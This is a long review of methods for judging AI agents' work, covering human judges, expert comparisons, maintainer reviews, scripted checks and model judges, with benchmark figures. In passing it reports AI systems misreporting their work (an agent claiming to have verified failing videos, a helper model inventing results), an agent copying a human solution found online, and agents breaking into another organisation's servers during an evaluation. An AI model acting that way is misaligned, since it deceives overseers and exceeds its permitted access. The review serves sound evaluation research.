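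The team drew 162 new scenarios at random from sessions in which people had tried to give the agent instructions it would struggle with. Each agent played each scenario ten times. Judges passed the agent with feedback training significantly more often than the same agent trained by imitation alone, and more often than an imitation agent over twice its size. The agent with feedback training also finished sooner.

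A third agent, trained on the programmed rewards of the six scripted tasks, did well on those tasks and poorly on the suite. The scripted tasks had predicted suite performance fairly well for agents that had never trained on them, but they predicted it poorly for this one.

Results from live sessions were consistent with those from the suite. The agent with feedback training succeeded in 89% of the sessions, which Abramson and colleagues put at 93% of the human level in one place and 92% in another. This 89% is not comparable with the 59% measured two years earlier, in 2020, and they do not compare the two. The room had changed, and sessions lasted five minutes instead of covering a single short task. The person giving the instructions now also decided whether the agent had succeeded, whereas in 2020 judges had watched recordings afterwards. Even the same team's success rates are comparable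 across years only if it reruns the old agent on the new test.

### SIMA and the rule about irrelevant actions

Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, moved the method from the playroom to commercial video games. Their agent, SIMA, sees the screen, uses the keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "go to your ship", most of which take under ten seconds to carry out. The evaluation covered seven environments and 1,485 tasks in nine skill categories.

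In research environments that could report their own state, a program checked whether the agent had succeeded. In two of the games, software could read on-screen messages, such as a notice that the player had collected wood. People judged the rest, typically with five judges watching each video. Each judge had played the game for at least 16 hours.

The judges worked under an unusually strict rule. They had to fail any run in which the agent first did something irrelevant, even if it then completed the task.

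The rule guards against accidental success. Game scenes often suggest what to do. As the authors point out, an agent that finds a knife, a cutting board and a carrot may cut the carrot without having read the instruction. An agent that tries one plausible action after another will eventually take the right one, and a judge who looks only at the outcome would have to pass it. The team tested a version of SIMA that received no instructions. On a set of tasks in the space exploration game No Man's Sky, it still succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the full agent. A more lenient rule would probably have raised the 11% figure.

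The same rule lowered the score of human players. Experienced players attempted the same No Man's Sky tasks, and the judges, who did not know they were watching people, passed only 60% of the runs. Experienced players know how to recharge the mining beam, a hand tool, but one failed that task after opening the starship menu first.

Abi Raad and colleagues take the 60% as a sign both that the tasks are hard and that the criteria are strict, but one percentage is not enough to separate the two explanations. Under this rule, an agent may fail because it did not do the task or because it took a detour while doing it. A user who wants to give an agent one instruction after another may care about both the outcome and the process, but would want to know which went wrong.

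### One instruction, two pass marks

Verdicts can depend heavily on how a judge reads the rule, as an invented example shows. Agent A makes ten attempts to "recharge the mining beam". One judge cares only about the outcome and passes every run in which the beam ends up charged. Another applies the strict rule and counts everything except the shortest route as "irrelevant", including anything the agent does afterwards. The last column applies the strict rule with three written clarifications: looking around is always allowed, opening a wrong menu is an irrelevant action, and nothing after the moment of success counts.

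| What agent A did | Runs | Outcome only | Strict, no clarifications | Strict, with written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharged the beam directly | 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looked around, then recharged it | 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Recharged it, then opened the starship menu | 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Opened the starship menu, then recharged it | 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Never recharged it | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
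| **Success rate** | | **80%** | **30%** | **50%** |

The agent is the same in every column. A second agent, B, that recharges the beam directly in six runs and never recharges it in the other four would score 60% on every reading. Agent A is ahead of B if only the outcome matters but behind under either strict reading, so the choice of pass mark can decide which agent looks better.

The written clarifications ensure that two judges who follow the strict rule will reach the same verdict and that a reader knows what the 50% refers to, but they don't make the rule correct. A better form would have judges record separately whether the beam ended up charged and whether the agent did anything irrelevant first. The team could then publish both rates from the same viewing.

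### Game agents since 2025

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the evaluation of SIMA's successor, which is built on Google's Gemini model. People still judge videos of tasks that no program can check, and each video gets five independent ratings. The automatic checks became stricter. For some tasks, the on-screen sign of success must now stay visible for several seconds, so an agent that opens the right menu and immediately closes it fails. Other tasks limit how much the agent may do after it has finished, because the team wanted to know whether the agent recognises that it is done, which is again a question about process.

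The original SIMA agent scored lower on the new tests than on the old ones, although it had not changed. Because the team reran it on the new tests, they could compare it fairly with the new agent, which succeeded about twice as often.

The SIMA Team also took more care over human baselines. Experienced players attempted the tasks both with the agents' time limits, some as short as three seconds, and without them. With the limits, people often failed because their attention wandered or the connection lagged. For two games that were new to the agent, the team recruited people who had never played them and counted only their first attempts. These players succeeded in roughly 32% of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 19% in Minecraft. The team warns against reading much into direct comparisons between people and agents, because people tended to run out of time, whereas agents explored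 badly.

Two benchmarks rely on automatic scoring. *GameWorld* (2026) gives agents 170 instructions in 34 browser games, each with a numerical target that a program can check. It reports a success rate and a progress score between 0 and 1, which gives credit for half-finished tasks. The progress score addresses the complaint that a pass-or-fail verdict counts a nearly complete animal pen the same as no pen, but only for tasks where a program can measure progress. *GameAnything* (2026) tests agents that modify games instead of playing them. Two automated evaluators score each item of a rubric, and another judge settles their disagreements.

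The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that a novice human reached 55.3% success and 64.1% progress on one set of game tasks. In these tasks, the game pauses while an agent's model computes its next action, so the agents' results don't measure speed, which was a large part of the difficulty for people in the SIMA tests. The survey cautions that task success measures behaviour only under the stated conditions, including timing.

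### When the pass mark moves

A supporter of side-by-side comparison can object that pass-or-fail verdicts depend on how strict each judge is. If one judge insists that potted plants stand upright and another does not mind, both will probably still prefer an upright row to a toppled one. But if they give pass-or-fail verdicts on the toppled row, they will disagree, and the agent's score will depend on which judge watched it. The same judge may also grow stricter or more lenient over the months. Abramson and colleagues found that scores in live sessions varied from person to person and from one session to the next for the same person.

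They reply first that every agent faces the same 160 scenarios, so people can no longer make the test easier for a weak agent. When agents outgrow the suite, the team can add scenarios in a numbered version and keep scoring agents on the old version as well. Because the judges' standards could still change, the team also slips reference episodes with known answers into their work at random and tracks their accuracy. They publish only the overall figure, the 90%, and not how it changed over time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pass mark drifted.

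Human baselines also help if the same judges score them under the same rule. A judge who becomes stricter will fail more people as well as more agents, so readers can look at the ratio of agent to human pass rates. On the No Man's Sky tasks, SIMA reached 34% and people reached 60%, which puts SIMA at a little over half the human rate. But the ratio depends heavily on which people took part, since average players scored 73% on the suite and experts scored nearly 100%. A strict rule may also penalise habits that people have and agents lack, such as opening a familiar menu without thinking. The ratio is also a relative score, which pass-or-fail verdicts were supposed to make unnecessary.

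Recordings offer a more direct remedy because they do not change. A team that wants to compare this year's agent with one from two years ago can mix the old videos with the new ones and have the same judges score both without knowing which is which. The team can then compare the old agent's new pass rate with its original one to measure how far the judges' standards have shifted.

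## The case for expert judges of finished work

Much professional work is already judged by whether someone accepts it. A client pays for a logo or sends it back, and the programmers in charge of a project accept a colleague's change or ask for corrections. Supporters of expert judging want to score agents by the same decision, which they think only a person who could do the task can make properly. Anyone who has played Minecraft can spot a waterfall in a video, but a reader without legal training may check a contract's spelling and layout and miss an unenforceable clause.

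Real clients complicate this argument because people often hire a professional for work they can't do themselves. A client may happily accept a contract that another lawyer would reject. The main studies therefore use professionals, or judges trained for the study, instead of paying clients. These judges are asked what a competent recipient would decide, though the wording of the question differs between studies.

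### As good as a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task has a written request, often reference files, and the deliverable the professional made, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, the deliverable took the professional 404 minutes on average.

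Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more deliverables and explained their choice in writing. The deliverables were unlabelled, though a model's style sometimes revealed which work was its own. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, scored 47.6%. In later results on the same benchmark, the top model scored roughly 74%.

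The method resembles BASALT's, except that every pair includes a professional's work, which gives the score a fixed point of comparison. That work may contain mistakes, though, and a tie with flawed work means only that the model's work is about as good. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an attempt to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses the same expert deliverables as reference points but does not assume that they are free of errors.

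A model's work can also lose to a professional's and still be usable. To measure how often this happens, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the catastrophic category, which includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the original judge and preferred the model's version. The rest, a little under half, were for work that the experts found acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

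GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use and everything that won or tied was fit, the same files would score about 82% when judged on whether they were usable rather than whether they won.

This difference affects estimates of how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who tries the model once, takes 109 minutes to review the result, and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. They use the win rate as the chance that the result is good enough, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. Using 82% instead makes the expert about 2.2 times as fast. The true figure presumably depends on how strict the expert is, and neither calculation includes the harm from rare catastrophic mistakes.

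### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures acceptance more directly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, assembled its 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. They took the original workers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

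Three judges assess each case. They see the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable and the agent's, and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The team first tried giving judges a rubric for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Judges now give a single overall verdict with a written reason.

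Some of these judges are subject experts and others are workers the team trained, so the Index relaxes the rule that only someone who could do the task may judge it. Judges can see what good work looks like from the freelancer's deliverable, which partly makes up for this. The deliverable also limits how strict they can be, because they are told to forgive the agent any minor flaw that the freelancer's version also has.

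The rating scale has a gap, however. Judges give the lowest of three ratings to work that is worse than the freelancer's and that a client would refuse. They give the middle rating to work that meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a client would accept. Work that is worse than the freelancer's but that a client would still accept fits neither description, and this was the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work in GDPval. Two judges could reasonably rate such work differently.

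The gap probably made little difference at first, because few deliverables were close to passing. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5% of projects. The team's review of about 400 evaluations found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos were eight seconds long instead of the eight minutes specified in the brief.

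Scores have risen since. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, puts the best result in July 2026 at 16.1%. The Decoder, a news site, attributes that result to Anthropic's Fable 5 and gives 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models also had stronger scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions), so the models themselves may not account for all of the rise.

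Much of the gap between 74% on GDPval and 16.1% on the Index must come from the tasks. The Index has longer projects and far more design and video. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because agents could already do many of those projects, which makes the Index harder than freelance work as a whole. But both benchmarks give the agent a clearer brief than many clients would. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained, even high scores would not imply that agents could take over whole digital professions.

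### Code to merge and research to publish

Maintainers are the programmers who decide whether to merge a proposed change into an open-source project. Many coding benchmarks replace their decision with automated tests. OpenAI has pointed out that such tests can be too strict. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied the opposite error, in which a change passes the tests but a maintainer would still reject it.

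METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers two projects and 18 tasks that had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had inadequate documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four changes, about a third of the time the original work took.

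Those reviewers did not maintain the projects, but METR (2026) hired four maintainers for a larger study. They reviewed 296 changes that AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written for three projects, along with 47 human-written changes that had already been merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, and asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should not insist on new tests.

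The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejected changes broke the project's style conventions, while others did not fix the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise.

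Expert judges already assess research papers, normally through peer review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for not relying on it. When the AI conference NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that got in.

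For each of two unpublished papers, the researchers who wrote it graded an agent's attempt at the same research question. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. They were told to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. On the conference's scale from 1 to 6, the researchers gave one agent's paper a 2 (reject) and the other's a 1 (strong reject).

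The reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and engineering, and found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early, and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent tried a handful of ways to detect a change in a model's data, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such method could work.

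### One deliverable, four answers

These studies measure different things, as an invented example shows. A retail chain wants a program that warns when its sales data no longer resemble the data used to train its forecasting model, plus a short report on how well the warnings work. An agent delivers a working program and a report that is correct but hard to read. A consultant given the same brief delivers an equally good program and a clearer report.

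| Question about the agent's work | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it as good as the consultant's? | No | The report is harder to read |
| Would the shops accept it? | Yes | The warnings work, and the report tells them what they asked |
| Would a maintainer merge the program into a shared software library? | No | It has no tests and repeats a function the library already has |
| Would a research conference publish the report? | No | The method is decades old |

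All four answers can be right. Remote Labor Index judges might pass or fail this deliverable, because a client would accept it but the consultant's is better.

The answers also depend on different things. The agent might win the comparison with the same files if the consultant had made an arithmetic error. Adding tests and removing the repeated function could get the program merged but would not help the shops. Passing a test that sounds harder also doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, a conference could publish a new method whose code no maintainer would merge and no shop could use.

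### The cost of expert time

GDPval is very expensive to run. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts by each model at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model. Even at one hour each, judging a single model would take close to a year of full-time expert work. Patwardhan and colleagues offer an automated grader as a cheaper option but don't consider it a full substitute.

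Judging took much less time for the Remote Labor Index, an average of 11.4 minutes, partly because judges could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Stopping early seems sensible for failures, since one corrupted file may be enough to reject a project that took a freelancer a week. To pass a project, however, a judge has to be satisfied with all of it, so Mazeika and colleagues audited every pass themselves. They could do this because there were so few passes, but an agent that passes 16.1% of projects creates more than six times as much auditing as one that passes 2.5%.

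Two of the paper's authors also looked for work that the judges had wrongly failed. They re-examined deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none. This is reassuring overall, but with a sample of 50 they could only put the error rate below 5.8%, so an agent with a published score of 2.5% could have a true score of around 8%.

The other studies saved money by collecting fewer judgments. METR recruited maintainers for only three of the benchmark's twelve projects and had one person review each change. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who could spend days on a review, so they studied only two papers. Two clear rejections help explain what went wrong, but they are too few to establish how often an agent would succeed.

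### Differences in house style

Experts may refuse good work because they would have done it differently. The maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had merged them. On average, they rated those changes 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

Dividing by the human acceptance rate is a reasonable way to allow for this, but that rate comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%.

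The gap between tests and maintainers also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap could reflect the project's standards or only that maintainer's. Two people reviewed the scikit-learn changes, but METR divided the work between them, so they never judged the same change.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to reduce differences of taste by telling judges to think as a reasonable client would. Their judges agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time, though judges who failed every project without opening it would have agreed every time. When judges compared two agents' deliverables, with ties allowed, they agreed 56.9% of the time. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time on comparisons with a professional's work, with half credit when one chose a winner and the other a tie.

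The worry is probably greatest for Kirgis and colleagues. Their reviewers had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI had written the paper they were grading, and were coauthors of the study. Several of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The team discloses all of this and has released the reviews so that other experts can disagree with them.

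In this case the bias may not have mattered much. The agents had already received many of the same criticisms, usually in milder form, from AI reviewing tools. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been grounds for rejecting them without review. A paper of middling quality would have been a much harder test of whether the reviewers could be fair to an approach other than their own.

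### What the finished file leaves out

An expert may be impressed by a tidy report without opening the spreadsheet behind it. GDPval's experts had all the files and had to justify their rankings in writing, but as in BASALT, a written justification doesn't prove that the judge looked at everything.

Judges on the Remote Labor Index get more specific training on this problem. They learn, for example, to watch for agents that deliver an ordinary image when the brief asks for vector graphics, which a printer can enlarge without blurring. The two look much the same on screen, so the judge has to check the file itself. The team built a viewer that opens dozens of file types, but excluded work it could not show, such as desktop applications. They also excluded back-end programming, where a client sees almost nothing of the work. The Index therefore provides little evidence of how well its judges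 would do when most of the work is out of sight.

METR's maintainers read the code, so they were less likely to be misled by a neat summary. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks because METR had restored each project to an old state in which those checks no longer worked. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. This may have made them more trusting than usual, though they still rejected some changes for failing to do the basic job.

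Sometimes even a careful reading of the finished work is not enough. METR excluded several runs from the earlier study after discovering that the agent had found the human programmer's solution online. A maintainer who saw only the resulting code would have had good reason to approve it. Kirgis and colleagues also checked their agents' logs and code, and found five cases in which a helper model had invented or misreported results. The main agent caught all five before they reached the papers, but a reviewer who saw only the finished paper could not have known whether it had.

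## The case for replacing the human verdict with tests or model judges

Supporters of automatic judging offer two remedies for the mistakes that human judges make.

One alternative to a human verdict is to have a program inspect what the agent produced. The program's result doesn't depend on how polished the work looks or how confident the agent's report sounds, which is useful because those reports are often wrong. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write code that produces a finished video with sound, and used programs to check each video's length, resolution and other technical requirements. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best systems, delivered 14 playable videos that failed a check. In 10 of those cases, it still claimed in its final report that it had verified the work.

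The other remedy is a model judge. The main argument for it is that human judges may not pay close enough attention. In the BASALT competitions, judges spent too little time on house comparisons to have watched two full-length videos. People can review an agent's work more closely, but this is very slow. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators who labelled every step of long computer tasks needed 5 to 20 hours per task. The most expensive model judge in the same study cost about $250 in total.

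### Checking the final state of a computer

OSWorld, a widely used set of 369 computer tasks, scores agents with scripts that people wrote for the individual tasks. One task asks the agent to use GIMP, an image editor, to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes. A simple script for this task could work as follows:

1. Before the run, the software restores the computer to a saved state, with a 2-megabyte image in a known folder.
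2. When the agent stops, the script looks for the compressed file in the agreed place. If there is no file, the run fails.
3. The script opens the file to confirm that it is a readable image.
4. It reads the file's size and compares it with the limit.
5. It compares the picture with the original, allowing for the small differences that compression causes. Without this step, a tiny blank image would pass.
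6. It returns a pass only if the file met every condition.

A person or model watching the screen can't do the fourth step, because the screen never showed the size of the compressed file. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a benchmark of model judges for computer tasks, uses this example to show the limits of screenshots.

The fifth step shows a weakness of scripts, which is that the writer has to anticipate problems like the blank image. If the agent also deletes an unrelated document, this script will still pass the run because it doesn't check for that.

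### What a passing check leaves open

The Youtu-Agent Team had people label 272 recorded runs from OSWorld because it wanted more reliable labels than OSWorld's scoring scripts provided. Annotators judged whether the computer's final state matched the instruction and whether the agent had caused unwanted changes that somebody would need to undo. Harmless extra clicks did not count against the agent.

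AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with built-in checks, gives a rough idea of how often scripts and people disagree. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that these checks matched human labels 94.6% of the time, which would mean about 11 disagreements on the 205 AndroidWorld runs in its collection. Either the script or the human could have been wrong in each.

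Tests of computer code can be too strict, as OpenAI has complained, or too lenient, as METR's maintainers found, and neither fault makes the benchmark's score look less precise. A test is too strict if, for example, it calls a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, because a correct solution that uses another name will fail. If a test covers only the usual case, it is too lenient, and code that breaks on an empty file can pass.

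Like other pass-or-fail verdicts, final-state checks usually give no credit for partial progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore divided their 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. They also worry that stronger agents will reach the correct final state by unacceptable means, and cite a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's servers during an evaluation.

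For work that people watch or read, a program can usually check only the file's technical properties, not the quality of its content. Diao and colleagues showed this by deliberately damaging 30 delivered videos. They put a grey box over the middle of the picture, blurred it, swapped the two halves of the video or substituted the soundtrack from another task. Apart from the versions with black frames, every damaged video passed all the program checks.

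The checks still detected missing videos, which the human judges could not have done because they compared only playable ones. Gemini 4 Argon ranked fourth on the quality of the videos it delivered, but it delivered only 77% of those required. It fell to seventh when the team counted missing videos as zero.

### Testing a model judge against people

Researchers validate a model judge by having people label a set of runs and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed. If the human labels are right, the rest of the judge's passes are false passes. Recall is the share of the runs people passed that the judge also passed. Researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

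Model judges did poorly on AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed had failed. The paper also reports a better result for WebJudge, the judge that comes with Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. WebJudge picks out the most relevant screenshots before deciding, and it agreed with people 85.7% of the time.

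Later studies cover phones and desktop computers. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six judging methods, each with five AI models, on 931 phone runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The more elaborate methods weren't reliably better than a simple one that gave the model 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. The simple method with Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 90.9%.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to judge agents on a simulated iPhone. The judge agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs, with a kappa of 0.77. All 128 runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, so the check is weaker evidence of how fairly the judge treated the other five models in the comparison, which included GPT-5.4 Mini itself.

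Precision and recall often trade off against each other. In *CUARewardBench*, the best single model, GLM-4.5V, reached 82.9% precision and 77.0% recall when prompted to look for redundant steps and the agent's first error. When it was asked only whether the run succeeded, its precision fell to 76.8% and its recall rose to 92.8%. The prompt's wording changed how strictly the model judged, much as a person's verdicts depend on how strictly they read the rule.

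The Youtu-Agent Team raised precision to 89.8% by accepting a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt all agreed. The published rates imply that this left about a third of runs without a verdict, presumably the harder ones. That may not matter much for selecting good training examples, since a developer can generate more runs, but it is a problem for a benchmark that has to score every run.

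### Why a pass can still be doubtful

Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria from the task description before seeing the run, which prevents it from fitting the criteria to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It separately checks for unrequested side effects, such as adding an item to a shopping cart when the user only asked about delivery times.

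They compared it with WebJudge and with the older WebVoyager judge on 106 web runs by a small agent, Fara-7B. The published rates imply that human judges passed only about 18 of these runs. The precision figures below are calculated from the same rates, and the last row is added for comparison.

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Recall | Failed runs that it passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
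| WebVoyager, with GPT-4o | 48% | 0.13 | 88% | 60% | About 22% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 64% | 0.26 | 88% | 40% | About 30% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 88% | 0.58 | 69% | 8% | About 63% |
| A rule that fails every run | 83% | 0 | 0% | 0% | No passes |

The last row shows why accuracy is a poor guide when most runs fail. A rule that ignores the run is more accurate than WebJudge. WebJudge's accuracy was also far below the 85.7% from its earlier validation. Both the agents and the human labels differed from those in that validation, so it is hard to say which caused the drop. But a judge that did well on one set of runs may not do well on another.

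The Universal Verifier passed only 8% of the failed runs, but because there were nearly five times as many failures as successes, more than a third of its passes were false. On a second set of 140 runs, people passed more than half, and almost all of the verifier's passes were correct. The judge was the same in both cases, so its precision depended heavily on how often the agent succeeded. Precision tends to be worst for weak agents, and their occasional reported successes may be exactly what a developer wants to know about.

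Stronger models don't automatically solve this. When the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge, the share of failed runs the judge passed on the 140-run set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

Someone who plans to act on a single pass verdict, for example by sending out the agent's work, should care most about precision, the probability that the verdict is right. Precision matters less for ranking agents. Across their 30 judges, Wang, Gu and colleagues found no correlation between a judge's precision and how closely its ranking of agents matched the human ranking. The correlation was 0.90 for F1, which combines precision and recall. This makes sense, because a judge that is equally lenient with every agent raises all their scores without changing their order.

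False passes should be especially harmful when developers train agents on the verdicts, because a false pass rewards the wrong behaviour, but the evidence for this is thin so far. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained agents with two equally accurate judges. The judge with higher precision produced the better agent when the two agents were compared at their best points in training, but at the end of training they tied on the full set of tasks.

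### Reading every step

A model that can read a whole run may not understand it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put each entire run, some with hundreds of screenshots, into a single request, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle them. The table compares the largest of these models with human annotators, using a version of F1 that gives common and rare labels equal weight.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
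|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was that subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model was nearly as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal, the judgement that matters most for a pass-or-fail verdict. It was much worse at recognising an impossible one, such as an instruction to choose a menu option that doesn't exist. People gave the label "not feasible" 15.3% of the time and the model only 5.1%. Letting the model reason for longer widened this gap, as it used the label 9.7% of the time with reasoning switched off.

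These results support using a model to measure how far an agent got. They give less support for using one to explain why the agent stopped, because the model may attribute a failure to the agent when nobody could have succeeded.

Giving a model judge more evidence doesn't always help. At about the same cost, Wang, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini either 16 fairly sharp screenshots of a run or 192 heavily shrunken ones. Its accuracy was 91.2% with 16 screenshots and 86.6% with 192. When Jang and colleagues had their judge assess each screenshot separately, it became more lenient but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

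Whether a judge tends towards false failures or false passes also depends on the model behind it. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 mistakes were false failures, often because the judge concentrated on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false passes. Typically the agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition, such as choosing the *nearest* car park. Changing the model behind a benchmark's judge may therefore unintentionally make the benchmark stricter or more lenient.

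### Ranking systems and certifying single videos

The study by Diao and colleagues shows most clearly that a judge can rank systems well and still be unreliable on individual runs. Nine agent systems each had an hour per task to produce a video from a written specification. The 239 tasks included classroom lessons, charts and game scenes, and the systems produced 1,927 playable videos.

Three panels of models judged every video. Two panels each consisted of a single Gemini model that watched the whole video with sound. In the third, GPT-5.6 Sol examined sampled frames and a Qwen model handled the sound. Each panel marked an average of 54 specific requirements as met or not and scored five aspects of quality from 1 to 5. People separately compared pairs of videos made for the same task, without knowing which systems had made them. They could choose one video, call a tie or mark both as bad.

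The average panel score ranked the nine systems as people did, except that it swapped the last two, giving a rank correlation of 0.98. The human ranking was fairly uncertain, though. Its published intervals imply that each system took part in only a few dozen decided comparisons, too few to separate the five systems in the middle from their neighbours. The match is impressive, but it may be partly luck.

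When people preferred one video in a pair, the panels' average scores were higher for that video only 73.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 86% when the scores were at least half a point apart and fell to 63% when the gap was under 0.2, as it was for about a third of pairs. People may not be much more consistent on comparisons like these. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, although on different work and with ties counted differently.

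Both results are possible because a ranking averages over many tasks. Suppose a judge picks the worse system's video in 40% of tasks, and its mistakes are independent. Over 239 tasks, the better system still has a more than 99% chance of winning a majority.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that always favour the same system. People chose GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the panels did. Diao and colleagues suggest that this is because the panels penalised Sol mainly on sound, which is only one of the five scores. Of Sol's 213 playable videos, 48 had no audio track, and a person may reasonably consider a silent video a failure however good it looks. Two of the three panels also gave slightly higher scores to the system built on their own model, but this barely affected the ranking.

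The most serious problem is that pairs people marked as "both bad" had an average panel score of 3.81 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.83 for pairs in which people chose a winner. Both videos scored below 3.5 in only 4% of the "both bad" pairs. A client who accepted every video scoring 3.5 or more would therefore receive many that people considered bad.

Judging success by the specific requirements doesn't give a more reliable pass mark. Diao and colleagues count a run as a strict success if it fails none of the core requirements. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 83.7%, 93.3% or 51.9% of tasks, depending on the panel. The published 76.3% is the average of these three figures. It is useful for comparing Opus with other systems judged by the same panels, but it shouldn't be read as the share of Opus's videos that a viewer would find satisfactory.

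### Labels that need checking themselves

Studies that validate model judges treat the human label as the truth. If people passed a run that didn't do the task, a model judge that correctly fails the run is scored as wrong, and one that makes the same mistake as the people is scored as right.

The labels can contain many such mistakes. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs from AgentRewardBench that people had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures. One expert did this, using the team's own definition of success, so the proportion is only a rough estimate. Suppose 27 of every 100 labelled successes are false and the labels have no other errors. A judge that copied the labels would score 100% precision, even though 27 of every 100 runs it passed were failures. A judge that got every run right would score only 73% recall.

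Developers also use labels to build their judges, which makes the problem worse. The Universal Verifier's main designer revised it over 32 experiments, measuring each version by its agreement with labels on the 140-run set. The team's annotators had produced those labels under the guidelines that the verifier follows. High agreement therefore shows that the verifier applies the team's idea of success, which others may not share.

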